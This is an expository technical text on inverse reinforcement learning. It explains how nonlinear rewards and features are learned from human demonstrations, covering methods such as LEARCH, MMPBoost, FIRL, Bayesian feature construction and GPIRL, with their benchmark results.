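In maximum-margin planning, misspecification shows up when no costs would make the planner reproduce a demonstration. This happens with the person from an earlier section who swings wide around obstacles on uniform grass. Planners usually keep some distance from obstacles to allow for the robot's size. Ratliff and colleagues point out that if the person leaves more room than that, cutting closer is cheaper under any positive cost for grass. Learning from this example drives down the cost of grass at the expense of other demonstrations. Ratliff and colleagues found that a high percentage of human examples have this problem to a small degree, and that people's paths are often a few percent longer than necessary.

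Such an example keeps pushing the cost of grass towards zero, which many planners don't allow. The remedy from that section, normalising each path's feature counts before subtracting them, never works against the ordinary update. Let U be the planner's counts, U_E the expert's, and θ the angle between them, and normalise each by dividing it by its length as a vector. The dot product of the ordinary update and the normalised one works out as

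(‖U‖ + ‖U_E‖)(1 − cos θ),

which is never negative, and is zero only if both paths cross the same mix of terrain.

Normalising protects the other examples, but the planner will still pass closer to the obstacles than the person did. That is fine if the person was careless. If the person wanted the extra room, the designer should add a feature for it, such as a blurred map of the obstacles. The designer can't tell from a single path which explanation is right.

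### Detecting that no weights fit

A robot can at least check how well its best explanation fits. In the maximum entropy model, the size of the weights reflects how reliably a person follows them. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, separate this size from the direction:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(−β w·f(ξ)), with ‖w‖ = 1.

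Here w·f(ξ) is a cost, and the robot estimates w and β together. If β is low for every direction w, the person's behavior looks almost random under every reward the robot can express, and the robot can stop and ask for clarification.

In one experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had three features: efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. When the participants kept the cup away from the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β for the correct weights. When they kept it away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, the probability spread over all the weights at the lowest values of β.

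The test failed when a known feature was correlated with the missing one. When the participants were in a different position, some paths that avoided their bodies also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently attributed those paths to the laptop. A poorly designed feature caused the opposite error. The table feature added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole path, so the ideal path dropped to the table at once. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so single demonstrations looked noisy even though the robot had the relevant feature. All 12 demonstrations together were enough to identify that feature.

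The same idea applies when a person pushes the arm to correct it. The robot compares the push u with u*, the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and estimates

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the cost of effort. A sideways push that happens to lower the arm slightly is an inefficient way to lower it, so β is small and the robot mostly ignores the push. A robot that trusted every push would change its weight on closeness to the table when the person only wanted the cup upright.

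In a study with 12 participants, estimating β significantly reduced errors on tasks where the robot lacked the relevant feature, and made no significant difference where the robot had the feature. Participants noticed less unintended learning, but did not rate the robot as better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, since ignoring a correction does not teach the robot what the person meant by it. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a low β can also mean that the model of human choice is wrong, rather than the features. More flexible rewards would make misspecification harder to detect, because some reward will usually fit any single input.

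### Asking for the missing feature

Once β is low, the robot can ask the person to teach it a feature. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) introduced feature traces for this. To teach distance from a laptop, the person places the arm above the laptop, where the feature is strong, and moves it away until the feature no longer matters. Each state in the trace should have a higher feature value than every state after it, so each pair of states gives one comparison. The average trace in the paper's data had 39 states, which gives 741 comparisons.

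A small neural network learns the feature from these comparisons. Training also pushes the feature towards one common value at the start of every trace and another at the end. The robot then adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero and uses the original correction to update the weights. The reward can remain linear in the features, even though the new feature is a nonlinear function of the robot's measurements.

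The researchers compared this with a neural network that learned the reward from demonstrations by maximum entropy. Both methods started with the same two known features and had to learn about a third. Feature traces gave a more accurate reward with every amount of data tested, up to ten traces or demonstrations, even though the demonstrations contained more states on average. In simulation, 12 people new to the method taught three features. Rewards built on their features were still more accurate than those the neural network learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm.

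This is good evidence that teaching a feature directly takes less data, but the participants all had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. Someone correcting a robot at home may not know how to demonstrate something like comfort. Bobu and colleagues also expect informative traces to be harder to give for features such as slowing down near objects, the kind of combination missing from the police example. Spurious correlations again caused problems, making it so difficult to train on positions and orientations together that the researchers used only one or the other.

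### Features that the teacher neglected

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) deals with a related problem, in which the robot has the right features but the person demonstrates some of them badly. It gives each feature its own reliability βᵢ alongside its weight wᵢ, so that the probability of a path ξ is proportional to exp(Σ βᵢwᵢfᵢ(ξ)). The demonstrations depend only on the product βᵢwᵢ, so if it is close to zero, the person may not care about the feature or may not have attended to it.

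The robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. It judges this by comparing the variation with that of simulated demonstrators who did or did not optimise the feature. A language model first removes features irrelevant to the task. The robot then names the uncertain feature, such as distance to the laptop, and asks for demonstrations that take it into account.

Twelve people tested the request on a real robot arm. When the robot named the feature, the new demonstrations raised the learned reward's score by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range of true rewards among the test paths. The score fell by 0.018 when the robot asked for more demonstrations without explanation, and by 0.016 when it first showed its current behaviour. The gain is small, and because the robot always named the correct feature, the study did not test how accurately it could diagnose the problem.

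*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaces the extra demonstrations with choices between two paths. The robot keeps what it learned about well-demonstrated features, discards its estimates for neglected features, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then asks mainly about the neglected features and tells the person to focus on them. In simulation, starting from these corrected beliefs beat standard preference learning by up to 30.8% when the robot asked few questions. In a user study, correcting the beliefs and telling people which features to focus on each improved the learned reward, and combining them helped more.

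Both methods need a list of candidate features at the start. A robot with only the features "fast" and "near police" could ask about each, but no answers would give it weights that fit a driver who slows down only near the police.

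## How did boosting and regression trees build nonlinear rewards?

A learner given only the features "fast" and "near police" can still fit a driver who slows down near the police if it combines the two itself. From 2007, researchers tried two main ways to do this. Boosting adds a series of small corrections to a cost function, each fitted to the places where the planner's path differs from the expert's. Feature construction starts with a large pool of simple measurements, called component features, and searches for combinations that explain the demonstrations.

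### Correcting a whole function

Linear maximum-margin planning compares the planner's path with the expert's and adjusts the weights. The same comparison can adjust a cost function c(f) that turns a cell's features f into a cost in any way at all. In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff and colleagues do this as follows:

1. Run the loss-augmented planner on each training map with the current costs.
2. Mark the features of every cell on the planner's path +1, for "raise the cost", and those of every cell on the expert's path −1, for "lower the cost".
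3. Fit a regressor, which is any method that predicts a number from features, to the marks.
4. Add a small multiple of the fitted function to c, and go back to step 1.

If both paths cross the same kind of ground equally often, the marks cancel and the cost of that ground stays the same.

The procedure follows from the maximum-margin objective. For one demonstration and a general cost function, the objective is

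R[c] = Σ c(f) over the expert's path − min over ξ of Σ (c(f) − l) over ξ,

where l is the loss of a cell. Let ξ* be the path that the planner returns. Now change the cost function from c to c + εh, where h is another function and ε is a small positive number. Unless two paths tie, ξ* remains the planner's choice, so the objective changes by

ε × (Σ h(f) over the expert's path − Σ h(f) over ξ*).

To reduce the objective, h should therefore be high on the planner's path and low on the expert's. The functional gradient is the direction in which to change a whole function, rather than a list of weights, to reduce an objective. Here it consists entirely of the marks. Following it exactly would change the cost only for feature values that occur on the two paths, which would not help on a new map.

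The regressor extends the marks to all other feature values. Ratliff and colleagues fit it by least squares. If y is a mark and h(f) is the regressor's output at feature values f, minimising Σ (y − h(f))² is the same as maximising Σ y h(f) − ½ Σ h(f)², so the fit favours agreement with the marks and penalises large outputs.

Linear maximum-margin planning is a special case. If h(f) = u·f, then Σ y h(f) equals u·(f(ξ*) − f(ξ_E)). The best u of a given length points along the difference in feature counts, which is the linear method's weight update without the penalty on large weights.

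A regression tree predicts a number through a series of yes-or-no tests, so it can fit nonlinear functions that the linear regressor cannot. Suppose a road has ten cells, with police near two of them. The expert drives slowly in those two and fast in the other eight. All costs start equal, and the loss is 1 in each cell where the planner's speed differs from the expert's. The loss-augmented planner therefore picks the opposite speed in every cell.

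| State | Whose path | Cells | Mark | Linear fit | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, no police | Planner | 8 | +1 | +0.6 | +1 |
| Fast, no police | Expert | 8 | −1 | −0.6 | −1 |
| Slow, near police | Expert | 2 | −1 | +0.6 | −1 |
| Fast, near police | Planner | 2 | +1 | −0.6 | +1 |

The linear fit matches the majority of the marks and raises the reward for fast driving everywhere, including near the police. Further rounds of boosting can't correct this, because a sum of linear functions is still linear. The tree splits on speed and then on whether police are near, so it has a separate branch for each combination and reproduces all the marks.

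### MMPBoost and LEARCH

Adding functions to a cost can make it negative, and A* can't handle negative costs. Moving a sum of trees back into the allowed range is harder than moving a list of weights.

MMPBoost, which Ratliff, Bradley, Bagnell and Chestnutt published in 2007, avoids the problem by returning to a linear cost in every round. It first learns weights for the existing features with maximum-margin planning. It then trains a classifier, such as a small decision tree, to distinguish the cells on the planner's path from those on the expert's. The classifier's output becomes a new feature, and the algorithm learns the weights again, so the cost remains a weighted sum over a growing list of features.

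LEARCH (short for "learning to search") takes the steps above but applies them to the logarithm of the cost. If s(f) is the log-cost, the cost is exp(s(f)), which is always positive. Each step now multiplies the cost instead of adding to it, so increasing s by 0.1 raises a cell's cost by about 10.5%, whether that cost was 1 or 1,000. Ratliff and colleagues argue that this suits robots because their cost functions need to cover a very wide range of values. They also report that LEARCH is simpler than MMPBoost, converges faster and tends to reach better solutions.

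The objective is convex in the cost function c because the total cost of any fixed path is linear in c and the earlier proof for linear rewards still applies.

The objective is not convex in the log-cost. Suppose the expert's route costs 1, a rival route consists of one cell with log-cost s, and the rival's loss is 1. The shortfall is 2 − exp(s) when that is positive. It equals 1.86 at s = −2, 1.63 at s = −1 and 1.00 at s = 0. A convex function with the same values at s = −2 and s = 0 would be at most 1.43 at s = −1.

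This does no harm if the log-cost can be any function. Every log-cost corresponds to exactly one positive cost, so a local minimum in one is a local minimum in the other, and every local minimum in the cost is global. But a practical regressor limits the log-cost to certain shapes. The average of two costs of the form exp(w·f), for example, is usually not of that form, so the proof that every local minimum is global no longer applies. Ratliff and colleagues prove that a small enough step along the exact functional gradient reduces the objective, but a regressor only approximates that gradient.

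### How much the exponential helps

The simplest version of LEARCH uses linear regressors, so its log-cost is a weighted sum of the original features. This log-linear version has the same features and number of weights as linear maximum-margin planning, and differs only in taking the exponential of the sum. Three cells with scores of 1, 2 and 3 have linear costs of 1, 2 and 3, but log-linear costs of 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. To avoid a cell with a score of 3, a planner would therefore cross at most three cells with a score of 1 under the linear cost, and at most seven under the log-linear cost.

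On the greyscale satellite image where linear planning had failed, log-linear LEARCH learned costs within six iterations that reproduced the expert's behaviour on a held-out region. It used the same blurred copies of the image as features and reached a much better objective value in 20 iterations than the linear method did in 300.

Ratliff and colleagues repeated the comparison with richer features, including colour classes, several spectral bands and texture. This time they trained both versions using functional gradients with linear regressors, and kept the linear costs positive by imposing a minimum value. The log-linear version again had a clearly lower loss on validation paths. Because the features and training method were so similar, the exponential probably accounts for most of the improvement. Some of the linear method's failures therefore came from adding the features up directly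 rather than from choosing the wrong ones.

### Footsteps and grasps

Two of the LEARCH studies involved choosing one option from a list rather than planning a path. The learning procedure is the same, except that the planner scores every option and picks the one with the best score.

In the footstep study, a four-legged robot had to choose the next position for a given foot from 961 possible locations. Some features described the movement, such as how far the robot would have to stretch and how stable its stance would be. Others described the terrain under the foot. An operator supplied the demonstrations by driving the robot by remote control. The regressors were small neural networks with 15 hidden units. On rocky ground, the learned cost favoured the same stable cracks as the operator. On flat ground, where only the movement features varied, the robot still chose steps its legs could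 manage.

The grasping study used a three-fingered robot hand. The direction of approach was fixed, and the learner chose among 2,496 combinations of hand rotation, finger spread and distance from the object. A person demonstrated 23 grasps in simulation. For each test, the researchers left out one example and trained on the other 22. The features described only the object's shape near the fingertips and palm, but the predicted grasps usually looked sensible on objects outside the training set.

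Both studies present their results as pictures, with no error rates or counts of successful grasps, so they show only that the method can work with few examples.

### Crusher

The off-road study used Crusher, a six-wheeled research vehicle that drove itself across rough country and planned long routes using maps made from satellite images and aerial laser scans. Engineers had been writing by hand the function that turned these data into costs, which usually took several days per site. With LEARCH, a person drew example paths on an aerial image instead, and the same paths could train a cost map from any subset of the data.

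Ratliff and colleagues compared a learned map with an existing hand-tuned one for an area of about 60 square kilometres. A team member who had not worked on either map's costs drew the validation paths. The learned map had an average loss of 0.551 on those paths, 18% lower than the hand-tuned map's 0.675.

The researchers then sent Crusher over two courses several times, changing only the map. They scored each run with the costs that the vehicle's onboard sensors assigned to the ground it crossed.

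| Course and map | Distance (km) | Average speed (m/s) | Total cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, learned | 6.63 | 2.59 | 11,108 | 23.6 |
| 1, hand-tuned | 6.49 | 2.38 | 14,385 | 264.5 |
| 2, learned | 6.01 | 2.32 | 17,942 | 100.2 |
| 2, hand-tuned | 5.81 | 2.23 | 21,220 | 517.9 |
| 2, no map | 6.19 | 1.65 | 26,693 | 224.9 |

With the learned maps, Crusher drove 2–3% further but incurred 23% less total cost on the first course and 15% less on the second. Two courses are a small sample, but LEARCH also became the project's default way to make maps in 2007 and 2008, and Crusher drove more than 600 km with those maps in official tests.

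Ratliff and colleagues' comparison of regressors is the most informative result for deciding how nonlinear a reward has to be. They tried linear functions, neural networks, regression trees, and a mixture. The mixture used linear regressors until they stopped making progress, then fitted one regression tree and added it as a new feature, so that later rounds could adjust its weight. The neural networks and trees often fitted the training paths better but did worse on validation paths. The mixture did best overall, and the researchers observe that it resembles the cost functions engineers wrote by hand, which were mostly linear with a few special cases.

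### Trees that build the features

Boosting adds corrections but cannot remove irrelevant features. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) introduced FIRL, an algorithm for cases where the designer supplies many component features, most of them irrelevant. FIRL builds logical conjunctions such as "fast and near police" and uses them as the features of a linear reward.

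A regression tree could find such conjunctions easily if it knew the reward in each state, but demonstrations contain only actions. FIRL therefore alternates between two steps:

1. Find a table of rewards, one per state, that makes the demonstrated actions optimal and is as close as possible to some weighted sum of the current features.
2. Grow a regression tree that predicts this table from the component features. Each leaf of the tree becomes a feature, equal to 1 in the states that reach it and 0 elsewhere.

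The list of features starts empty. The first step solves a quadratic program for the reward and value of each state, subject to linear constraints. In demonstrated states, the expert's action must have a higher value than the others by a small margin. In all other states, the state's value must be at least as high as that of any action. Many reward tables would satisfy these constraints. The objective, a sum of squares, favors rewards that the current features can nearly express, which moves the table towards a simpler structure in each round. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the method searches for the smallest tree whose rewards are still consistent with the demonstrations.

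A tree with three leaves can represent the reward of the driver who slows down near the police. The leaves are slow, fast with no police nearby, and fast near police, and their weights equal the true rewards of 0, 1 and −10. Both splits in the tree use component features, so the reward also works on any other road where a learner can measure speed and the distance to the police. Levine and colleagues list this kind of transfer as one of the method's purposes.

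### Lawful and outlaw drivers

Levine and colleagues tested FIRL on a simulated highway where cars could drive at speeds from 1 to 4. The "lawful" expert drove fast but not in the right lane, and the "outlaw" expert drove fast except near police cars. Neither preference is a weighted sum of the component features.

They also compared FIRL with MMPBoost, using decision trees of depth 5. Because MMPBoost cannot discard features, they made two more versions that started with a single feature, either "speed 1" or "middle lane", and could add others only through the trees. "Speed 1" was a helpful hint because the linear methods' most common mistake was to drive at that speed. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result for the lawful driver first, then the outlaw driver.

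| Method | Actions predicted wrongly | Distance from expert's feature expectations | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% / 0% | 0 / 0 | 2.41 / 2.38 |
| FIRL | 22.9% / 24.2% | 0.025 / 0.027 | 2.31 / 2.38 |
| MMPBoost from "speed 1" | 24.1% / 24.8% | 0.088 / 0.073 | 2.41 / 2.54 |
| MMPBoost from "middle lane" | 25.6% / 25.6% | 0.086 / 0.067 | 1.50 / 1.80 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% / 26.7% | 0.113 / 0.090 | 1.07 / 1.06 |
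| Linear maximum-margin planning | 27.0% / 27.2% | 0.111 / 0.096 | 1.07 / 1.06 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% / 39.3% | 0.202 / 0.164 | 1.05 / 1.06 |
| Random | 42.7% / 41.4% | 0.220 / 0.184 | 1.05 / 1.05 |

FIRL and linear planning have nearly the same share of wrong actions, but they differ in the other columns. The linear methods' policies drove at close to the lowest speed almost all the time, and ordinary MMPBoost did no better. When started from "speed 1", MMPBoost matched the lawful expert's average speed exactly, but videos showed its policy speeding in the right lane. In the outlaw's case, it often sped past the police.

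Levine and colleagues attribute the difference to which states each method uses. MMPBoost's classifiers are trained only on cells along the expert's path and the planner's path, so an irrelevant feature that happens to differ between the two appears useful. FIRL's quadratic program covers every state. This also makes FIRL harder to apply to large maps, because its program has unknowns for each state, while boosting only has to call a planner.

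FIRL's inventors ran the test, which had many distracting features, a situation FIRL was built for and MMPBoost was not. They did not include LEARCH, which its developers consider better than MMPBoost.

Later methods also use trees to learn rewards from other kinds of data. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) uses a person's choices between pairs of trajectories rather than demonstrations. Its algorithm uses least squares to convert the choices into one score per trajectory. It then grows a tree over states and actions, each time adding the split that best explains the scores. When the tree reaches its maximum size, the algorithm undoes the splits one by one and keeps the version that best balances agreement with the person's choices against the number of leaves.

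### Features that overlap

Each state reaches one leaf of a tree, so in FIRL only one feature is active at a time. This is inefficient when preferences are additive. A sum of five independent yes-or-no features needs five weights, but a tree needs 32 leaves to represent the same reward, one for each combination.

*Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) allows conjunctions to overlap. The reward is a weighted sum of an unknown number of conjunctions. For each component feature, a conjunction can include the feature, include its negation, or leave it out. The 31 component features in the paper's highway test therefore give 3³¹ possible conjunctions, or about 618 trillion.

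To keep the list short, they start with a probability distribution that favours few conjunctions built from few components. It uses the Indian buffet process, in which components join conjunctions one at a time, as customers choose dishes at a buffet. The m-th component joins each existing conjunction with a probability proportional to the number of components already in it, then starts α/m new ones on average. The expected number of conjunctions is α(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows only with the logarithm of the number of components. With α = 1 and 128 components, it is 5.4. Another part of the distribution switches off many components altogether.

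The algorithm then samples conjunctions and weights in proportion to their probability given the demonstrations. It proposes one small change at a time, such as adding a component to a conjunction or altering a weight, and is more likely to keep changes that make the expert's actions more probable. Scoring each proposal needs the best policy's values under the new reward, so the search involves a great deal of planning.

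Choi and Kim tested the method on a 32-by-32 grid with coloured objects. The true reward was 1 in cells less than 3 steps from colour 1 and less than 2 from colour 2. It was −2 in cells close to colour 1 but not to colour 2, and 0 elsewhere. The component features compared the distance to each colour with every possible threshold. FIRL built 21 features, while the Bayesian method built four:

| Conjunction | Weight |
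|---|---|
| Near colour 1 and near colour 2 | 8.61 |
| Near colour 1 and not near colour 2 | −11.53 |
| Near colour 1, not near colour 2, and less than 9 from colour 3 | −7.29 |
| Not less than 9 from colour 3 | 0.51 |

The first two have exactly the right components and thresholds. The others involve colour 3, which has no effect on the true reward, so a short, readable list can still contain false features. Choi and Kim also measured how much value a policy loses by following the learned reward. The loss was smaller with their method than with FIRL, both on the grid and on a simulated highway.

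On that highway, FIRL failed to find good features for an expert who avoided high speeds near the police, although it had learned this kind of preference in Levine and colleagues' own test. The two tests used different component features and amounts of data, and each was run by the inventors of the method that won it, so it is unclear how reliable FIRL is.

### San Francisco taxis

Choi and Kim also applied their method to 500 trips by ten San Francisco taxi drivers, on a network of 20,531 road segments. The component features described each road's type, speed limit, number of lanes and whether it was one-way, as well as the angle of each turn. The linear methods used these features directly. "Turns" is the share of correct choices at junctions, and "route" is the share of distance on the correct roads.

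| Method | Turns | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.1% | 32.9% |
| Weights from counting how often drivers used each feature | 83.8% | 43.4% |
| Maximum entropy, linear | 80.3% | 42.8% |
| Bayesian, linear | 85.0% | 46.9% |
| Bayesian, with conjunctions | 86.3% | 48.7% |

The last two rows are the best test of the conjunctions, because both methods use the same model of how drivers choose. Conjunctions added 1.3 percentage points for turns and 1.8 for the route, though the route difference is less than two standard errors. The linear reward alone provided nearly 90% of the improvement over the shortest path.

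Six of the nine learned features are single component features, such as hard left turns, which have the largest penalty. The other three are conjunctions, one of which penalises turning off a highway except by a soft right, the usual way onto an exit ramp. As with Crusher, the best reward was mostly linear with a few special cases, although here an algorithm found the special cases.

### Where the candidates come from

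FIRL and the Bayesian method both need someone to supply the component features. If no feature measures where the police are, neither method can build a conjunction that depends on their location. Choosing a large pool of features is easier than choosing a short list, because irrelevant features do less harm, but it still requires knowledge of the task.

Another approach generates candidate features mechanically from the state variables. Polynomials are a natural choice, and the reward remains linear in its weights. Suppose an expert keeps a cart near the centre of a track, at position x = 0. If the only feature is x, a learner can match the expert's average of zero by swinging far to the left and then equally far to the right. Adding x² rules this out, because the learner must then match the spread of positions as well as their average. Adding the product of two variables makes the learner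 also match how they vary together.

Ten state variables give 65 candidate terms up to degree two and 285 up to degree three, so it is necessary to select a few. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) selects from nonlinear functions of the state using only the states in the expert's trajectories, without component features from a designer or human rankings. The resulting reward is explicit and has a small number of terms that people can read. A term such as x² is easy to interpret if x is a position, but would mean little if x were the brightness of one pixel in a camera image.

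Some systems from 2025 and 2026 get their candidate features from a language model instead. The model takes a few demonstrations and generates a library of features that can be reused for related tasks. A Bayesian learner then combines the features into logical rules, though these rules may choose actions directly rather than define a reward. In other systems, the language model writes the reward itself as a program. Such a program can easily include a line that subtracts 11 whenever the car is both fast and near police, and a person can check that line.

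A program has no gradient with respect to its structure, so the search has to propose a reward, compare the resulting behaviour with the demonstrations, and revise the reward. If the language model supplies only the features, a convex method can still fit the weights.

Language models can also supply information that the demonstrations lack. In Lavaland, where the training maps contained no lava, a language model could suggest a feature for lava and guess that its weight should be negative. Syed and Schapire's game method needs the sign of each weight, so it could use such guesses. But training would not correct a wrong guess about lava, because none of the demonstrations involve it.

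## How did Gaussian processes learn nonlinear rewards?

Boosting and FIRL build a nonlinear reward from pieces such as regression trees and conjunctions. A Gaussian process instead relies on the assumption that states with similar features have similar rewards. In 2011, the researchers who had developed FIRL combined this assumption with the maximum-entropy model of behaviour in an algorithm called GPIRL.

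### A distribution over reward functions

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. *Regression*, a chapter of Rasmussen and Williams's textbook on the subject, defines it by what happens at finitely many inputs. Applied to rewards, the definition means that the rewards of any finite list of states have a joint Gaussian distribution. Before any data arrive, each reward usually has a mean of zero, and a function called the kernel gives the covariance between the rewards of two states. GPIRL uses a version of this kernel:

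k(s, s′) = β exp(−½ Σᵢ λᵢ(fᵢ(s) − fᵢ(s′))²)

Here β is the variance of each reward, and λᵢ is a relevance weight for feature i. If the relevance weight of a car's colour is zero, two states that differ only in colour must have the same reward. A large relevance weight lets the reward change quickly as the feature changes.

For the driver who speeds except near the police, the combination

r(slow, no police) − r(fast, no police) − r(slow, near police) + r(fast, near police)

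is −11, but it is 0 under any linear reward in "fast" and "near police". Under the kernel above, with both relevance weights equal to 1, it has a standard deviation of 0.79√β. With β = 196, a value of −11 is only one standard deviation from zero, so the learner needs no third feature to represent it.

Very large relevance weights would make the four rewards independent, as in a table, and weights of zero would make them all equal. The weights therefore control how far the learner generalises from one state to another.

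### The linear reward as a special case

Suppose a designer keeps the linear reward w·f(s) but gives each weight an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance σ². The rewards of any list of states are then sums of the same Gaussian weights, so they are jointly Gaussian. Their covariance is

E[(w·f(s))(w·f(s′))] = σ² f(s)·f(s′),

because E[wᵢwⱼ] is σ² when i = j and zero otherwise. A linear reward with a Gaussian prior on its weights is therefore a Gaussian process with the kernel σ² f(s)·f(s′), known as a linear kernel.

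The log of this prior is −‖w‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant, so finding the most probable weights means maximising the log-likelihood minus a penalty on the squared weights. Maximum-margin planning uses the same kind of penalty.

*Regression* explains that the exponential kernel corresponds to a linear model with infinitely many features. The learner never has to list these features, because the calculations use only the kernel.

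### Learning from actions instead of rewards

Ordinary Gaussian process regression fits a function to measured outputs. In inverse reinforcement learning nobody measures the rewards, so Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, replaced the measurements with the maximum-entropy likelihood of the expert's actions. Their algorithm works as follows:

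1. Choose a set of inducing points, which are points in feature space where the algorithm will learn the reward directly. Levine and colleagues used the feature values of every state in the demonstrations, plus some random states.
2. Guess the rewards u at these points, along with β and the relevance weights.
3. Extend the rewards to every state with r(s) = k(s)·K⁻¹u. Here K is the matrix of covariances between inducing points, and k(s) lists the covariances between state s and each inducing point.
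4. Compute the soft values Q and V for these rewards, and add up Q(s, a) − V(s) over the demonstrated actions to get their log-likelihood.
5. Add the log prior, −½u·K⁻¹u − ½ln|K| plus a term for β and the relevance weights.
6. Change u, β and the relevance weights to increase the total, and return to step 3.

The third step is approximate. Knowing the rewards at the inducing points leaves some uncertainty about the reward everywhere else, and an exact calculation would average the likelihood over that uncertainty. This average is an integral with no closed form, so Levine and colleagues set the uncertainty to zero, which gives every state its mean reward and removes the integral. They consider this appropriate because they would also use the mean to predict rewards on a new map.

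In the log prior, the term −½u·K⁻¹u penalises rewards that vary more than the kernel suggests, and −½ln|K| favours simple kernels. The algorithm could make the second term infinitely large by shrinking β and the rewards to zero, which would return the zero reward that Ng and Russell had to exclude. In ordinary regression the measured outputs prevent this. GPIRL has no measured rewards, so it needs an extra prior that penalises kernels under which one inducing point's reward determines another's. A further penalty, the sum of ln(λᵢ + 1), pushes the relevance weights of unhelpful features towards zero.

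### What the learned reward looks like

Writing α for K⁻¹u turns the formula in step 3 into

r(s) = α₁k(s, x₁) + α₂k(s, x₂) + …,

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the inducing points. The learned reward is a weighted sum of bumps, one centred on each inducing point. If the kernel is fixed, these bumps are fixed features and the reward is linear in them, so the earlier results on convexity apply under the same conditions. Learning the relevance weights changes the shape of the bumps, and the problem is then no longer convex in general.

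Suppose the reward for driving fast depends on one feature, the distance to the nearest police car. Suppose also that the algorithm has learned a reward of −10 at 0 car lengths and 1 at 4 car lengths, with a relevance weight of 0.25.

| Distance (car lengths) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | −10 | −8.3 | −4.8 | −1.2 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Straight line through the same points | −10 | −7.25 | −4.5 | −1.75 | 1 | 17.5 |

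At a distance of 10, the straight line predicts an implausibly high reward. The Gaussian process predicts a reward near its prior mean of zero because no inducing point is close. That is also wrong if the driver enjoys speeding on an empty road, so the inducing points have to cover the range of feature values that matters.

The Gaussian process's reward also changes gradually between 0 and 4, although the driver's true reward may jump at a fixed distance. To handle such jumps, Levine and colleagues offer a warped kernel, which passes each feature through an S-shaped curve before comparing states. The curve stretches the region around the jump and compresses the rest, and the algorithm learns where to centre the curve.

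Expert demonstrations generally lack information about bad states because experts avoid them. Lee, Choi and Oh address this problem with a Gaussian process that also learns from demonstrations of what not to do.

### Objectworld

Levine and colleagues introduced a benchmark called Objectworld, a 32 by 32 grid with randomly placed objects that each have an inner and an outer colour. The reward is positive in cells that are both within 3 cells of outer colour 1 and within 2 cells of outer colour 2, negative in other cells within 3 cells of outer colour 1, and zero elsewhere. Inner colours and all other outer colours are distractors.

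The agent can step in four directions or stay put, and 30% of its actions send it in a random direction. With C possible colours, the learner receives 2C distances, one to the nearest object of each inner and outer colour. In another version, it receives 64C yes-or-no features, each comparing one of those distances with a whole number from 1 to 32.

Each demonstration had eight steps and came from a noisy expert who followed the maximum-entropy model. The researchers scored each learned reward by computing the best policy for it and measuring how much less true reward that policy earned than the best possible one. They tested on the training grid and on four new grids with the objects in different places, and repeated each test eight times.

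With 16 or more demonstrations, GPIRL consistently learned rewards that performed as well as the true one, even though 16 demonstrations cover at most 128 of the 1,024 cells. It still did so as the number of colours rose from 2 to 12. Linear maximum entropy and FIRL improved with more demonstrations but stayed behind. Linear maximum entropy could not represent the conjunction of two distances, and a prior that favoured weights of zero helped only somewhat. FIRL can represent conjunctions, but it assumes an optimal expert, so it built an overly complicated reward to explain the expert's mistakes.

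The simulated expert's mistakes followed the model of the expert that GPIRL uses, which gave GPIRL an advantage over FIRL. The comparison between GPIRL and linear maximum entropy is fairer because both methods use that model.

### Speeding near the police

The highway benchmark also included human demonstrations. The car could change lanes on a three-lane road and drive at up to four times the speed of traffic. The task was to drive as fast as possible without exceeding twice the speed of traffic when within two car lengths of a police vehicle. The features were the car's speed, its lane, and its distances, by lane, to the nearest car, motorcycle, civilian vehicle and police vehicle in front and behind.

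With yes-or-no features, GPIRL was only modestly better than the older methods on the training roads but much better on new ones. Levine and colleagues conclude that the older methods had learned a reasonable reward for the training road but expressed it in terms of the wrong features. A reward based on some other feature can produce the same behavior as a penalty for speeding near police on one road, but fail on another where the vehicles are in different places. With distances as features, the linear methods had difficulty even on the training roads.

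GPIRL also recovered the intended policy from people's imperfect driving more accurately than competing methods did. It did about as well with these demonstrations as with simulated ones, which suggests that the maximum-entropy model describes human error reasonably well in this task.

Levine and colleagues chose both benchmarks to be hard for linear methods. They expect linear maximum entropy to do about as well as GPIRL if the designer already has features whose weighted sum gives the reward, but say this is often difficult to ensure in practice.

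### The costs

GPIRL's result can depend on where the search starts, because the problem has local optima. The warped kernel makes this worse. As its S-shaped curve steepens, the gradient with respect to the curve's centre falls to zero, so the search can stop with the jump in the wrong place. Levine and colleagues needed several random restarts to find a good solution consistently.

Each update also inverts the matrix K, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of inducing points. Using all 1,024 cells of Objectworld would make the inversion 512 times slower than using 128. If the number of inducing points is fixed, the time needed to extend the reward grows only in proportion to the number of states. However, step 4 still requires solving a planning problem at every update.

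Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, removed the planning problem for machines with continuous, predictable motion. Let g be the gradient of a path's total reward with respect to the demonstrated actions, and H the matrix of second derivatives. They approximate the log-likelihood of the demonstration by

½ g·H⁻¹g + ½ ln|−H| + constant.

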